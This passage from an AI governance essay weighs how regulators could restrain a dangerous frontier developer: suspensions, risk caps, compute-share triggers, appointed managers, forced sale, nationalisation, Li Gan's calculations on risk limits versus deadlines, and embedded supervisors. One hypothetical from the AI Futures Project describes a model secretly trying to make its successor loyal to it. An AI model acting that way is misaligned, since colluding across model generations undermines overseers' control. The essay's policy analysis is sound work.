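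| Appoint a manager | Owners lose control and perhaps their shares | If the manager halts the dangerous work |
| Force a sale | Owners, if they must accept a low price | Only if the buyer is more careful |
| Take the company into public ownership | Owners, unless the state compensates them, and taxpayers if it makes losses | Only if the government is more careful |
| Liquidate the company | Owners, staff and customers | Its own work stops, but copied weights and departing staff remain |

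Suspending one model makes sense when inspectors can trace the fault to it. In an example from the AI Futures Project, a company catches its current model trying to make the next model loyal to the current one. Slowing down would help, but it is more urgent to withdraw the model until the company has a good answer to the problem.

The right kind of suspension depends on where the danger comes from. Li Gan separates *state hazard*, the monthly danger from having a model of a given ability in use, from *step hazard*, the danger of training a more capable one. A ban on new training stops the step hazard but leaves the existing model in use, while an order to withdraw that model still lets the developer train the next one. If the two hazards are equal, either order alone removes only half the danger.

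A *risk cap* gives a developer more freedom, because it could meet the cap by slowing down, using a safer design, or monitoring its models more closely. The AI Futures Project's example would require each company to keep the chance of an existential disaster below 1 percent a month. That is still a very loose limit. The project notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour, and that its limit applies to something much worse than a plane crash. At $10,000 billion of harm, a 1 percent monthly risk has an expected cost of $100 billion, more than three times the value of waiting in the first example.

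*Graduated triggers* would work like prompt corrective action in banking, with tighter restrictions as the danger grows. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* suggests setting thresholds for when automated AI research is likely to pose severe risks, and shifting companies' resources once they cross one. The AI Futures Project offers several restrictions that could serve as steps:

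- requiring a developer to use at least 70 percent of its computing power to serve customers and 25 percent for safety research that it publishes
- letting it use only models that finished training at least nine months earlier for AI research
- requiring it to use all its computing power for customers, which would halt the training of new models.

It is easier for auditors to check where computing power goes than to estimate the chance of a disaster. These rules on computing power would also let the developer keep earning money, which reduces the temptation to gamble. But serving more customers with a dangerous model could increase the danger, so the rules suit a developer whose next model is the problem better than one whose current model is.

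A *government-appointed manager* could run an AI developer as a conservator runs a failing bank, though nobody appears to have published a detailed plan. The manager would gain nothing from an early release and could keep the staff and customers, which would preserve most of C. But the manager would depend on senior staff to explain the models, and those staff could resign or hide problems. Shareholders who expected to get the company back would still have a stake in its future but could do little to protect it.

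A *forced sale* would remove the owners and keep the service going. But few buyers could afford Anthropic, and those with the skill to run it would mostly be its rivals. The buyer would also take on the safety problem that prompted the sale. Selling to a rival might still reduce the danger by leaving fewer companies competing, though customers would have less choice.

People propose public ownership for different reasons. Schneier and Sanders want it if the companies fail financially, whereas *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman, 2026) argues that AI is too dangerous to leave with private owners. Altman has said that it might be better if the creation of human-level AI "were a government project", though he thought this unlikely, according to Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry*. Adam Thierer opposes the idea in R Street Institute's *The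 United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointing out that every major technological revolution has brought similar calls for political control.

A government that owned an AI laboratory would not need to please investors, but it might want to win a race with China. Trump has said that "whoever wins AI wins". A government with that goal could push its laboratory to move faster than a private company would, and a separate regulator would find it hard to stop its own government.

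### What can a regulator promise?

A regulator that gives an unsafe developer time to improve would like to promise the public that the monthly risk will stay below a limit, and promise the industry that the delay will not let a foreign rival take the lead. Li Gan shows that the regulator cannot guarantee both unless it knows something about how quickly safety research reduces risk.

His example again uses the AI Futures Project's scenario, in which an 18-month takeoff at full speed carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. The example limits each of three companies to a hazard of about 1.6 percent a month and allows no advance to arrive more than 12 months late. The calculation has four steps.

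1. Without any safety research, the state hazard from the final model would be about 57 times the limit.
2. Safety research must therefore halve the hazard almost six times.
3. If developers used all their computing power for safety, each halving would take 2.9 months, so the whole job would take at least 17.2 months.
4. Developers have 30 months, which is the original 18 plus the permitted delay of 12.

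Safety research can be somewhat slower than Li Gan assumes and still finish in time. But if its productivity is below about 57 percent (17.2 / 30) of the assumed level, no rule can satisfy both promises.

Developers must also build the models within those 30 months. Li Gan's solution is to spend the first 12 months entirely on safety and then follow the original schedule a year late. Computing power quadruples during that year, so developers can match their original pace with an eighth of their computing power instead of half. They put the rest into safety.

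| Productivity of safety research, compared with the assumed level | Can the regulator keep both promises? |
|---|---|
| Below 57% | No |
| 57% to 69% | Unknown |
| 69% or more | Yes, by learning first |

At 69 percent, this plan cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers get no service for 30 months, but they lose only 13 percent of the service's value over five years because it becomes much more valuable later. If the regulator can be sure that research is at least as productive as assumed, 7.5 months of learning is enough and the five-year loss falls to about 4 percent.

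Li Gan doesn't address how the developers would pay their bills. Anthropic's computing commitments come to about $246 billion over the first 30 months, if the later payments are spread evenly. That would use nearly all of its cash, and it would still have to pay staff while earning no revenue. A regulator might therefore have to either arrange a financial rescue alongside the strictest version of the plan or choose a slower version that lets developers keep some customers.

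A regulator can't guarantee both a firm limit on risk and a fixed date for progress, but it can guarantee one of them. If it limits risk, the delay depends on how productive the research is. At half the assumed productivity, the rule in Li Gan's simulation delays progress by 25 months, and at a quarter, by 52 months. If the regulator instead fixes the shares of computing power, the dates are certain but the risk depends on what the research achieves. In Li Gan's example, developers may use only 7.7 percent of their computing power for capability research and must use 25 percent for safety research. If the safety research achieves nothing, these shares raise the chance of catastrophe by about 5 percentage points, because developers run dangerous models for longer.

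If safety research is equally productive throughout and its results carry over to later models, a pause reduces risk most at the start. In the main scenario, three-quarters of the danger comes in the last three months, so a regulator that waits for clear danger has very little time left. Li Gan finds that a later pause can be better if more capable models make safety research more productive and early findings lose much of their value.

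These figures depend on the AI Futures Project's judgments and on the assumption that the hazard is measurable. The general result doesn't depend on the specific values of 75 percent and 12 months. Before setting both a safety limit and a deadline, a regulator must find evidence that safety research can reach the limit by the deadline.

### Supervisors who stay with the company

Supervisors monitor large banks throughout the year rather than relying on an annual inspection. In 2014 the Federal Reserve assigned teams of 15 to 20 people to each of the eight largest American bank holding companies. They read internal reports, attend meetings and ask managers to explain their decisions. The government examiners in ARI's plan would do similar work.

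The small number of companies makes this practical. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) counted five to ten American companies building frontier systems. A team of 20 at each would require at most 200 people, though the government would have to compete with developers for qualified staff.

Continuous supervision would help most in estimating q and h, the two numbers a regulator cannot get from a company's accounts. Supervisors could watch whether a repair was working and ask about odd events before anyone understood them. A supervisor with access to OpenAI's systems in May might have asked where the unauthorised traffic was coming from, although OpenAI's own engineers had the same chance and missed the traffic's importance.

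Supervisors need access, and someone must have the power to act on what they find. Rosenbacke and colleagues argue that different parties now hold the power to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, with nothing to connect them. They propose a supervisor with authority to stop a system, and a record that names who approved each important decision and who objected beforehand. They also want developers to publish how long they take to build their systems and to check them. A growing gap between the two would be a sign that a regulator's estimate of h was out of date.

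Developers can begin supervision before a law requires it. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that banking supervision started as an agreement among the supervised banks, and that a single AI laboratory could publish its decision records on its own. Voluntary supervision is much weaker than supervision required by law, though, because the company can end it when it becomes inconvenient.

Supervisors who spend years with one company may also come to share its views or hope to work there. Bank supervision has long had this problem. Rotating supervisors between companies helps, but they lose some of the detailed knowledge that makes them useful. Automatic triggers leave less room for favours, and a published record would show when a supervisor had ignored a warning.

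Before deciding how strict to be, governments can build the capacity to judge whether a fault in a developer's systems is repairable. Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, recommend avoiding heavy regulation for now while preparing to regulate well if it becomes necessary. If a government starts hiring only after a fault appears, it will have to rely on the developer's own assessment. A supervisor who already knows the developer's systems can estimate within days whether the fault is repairable.
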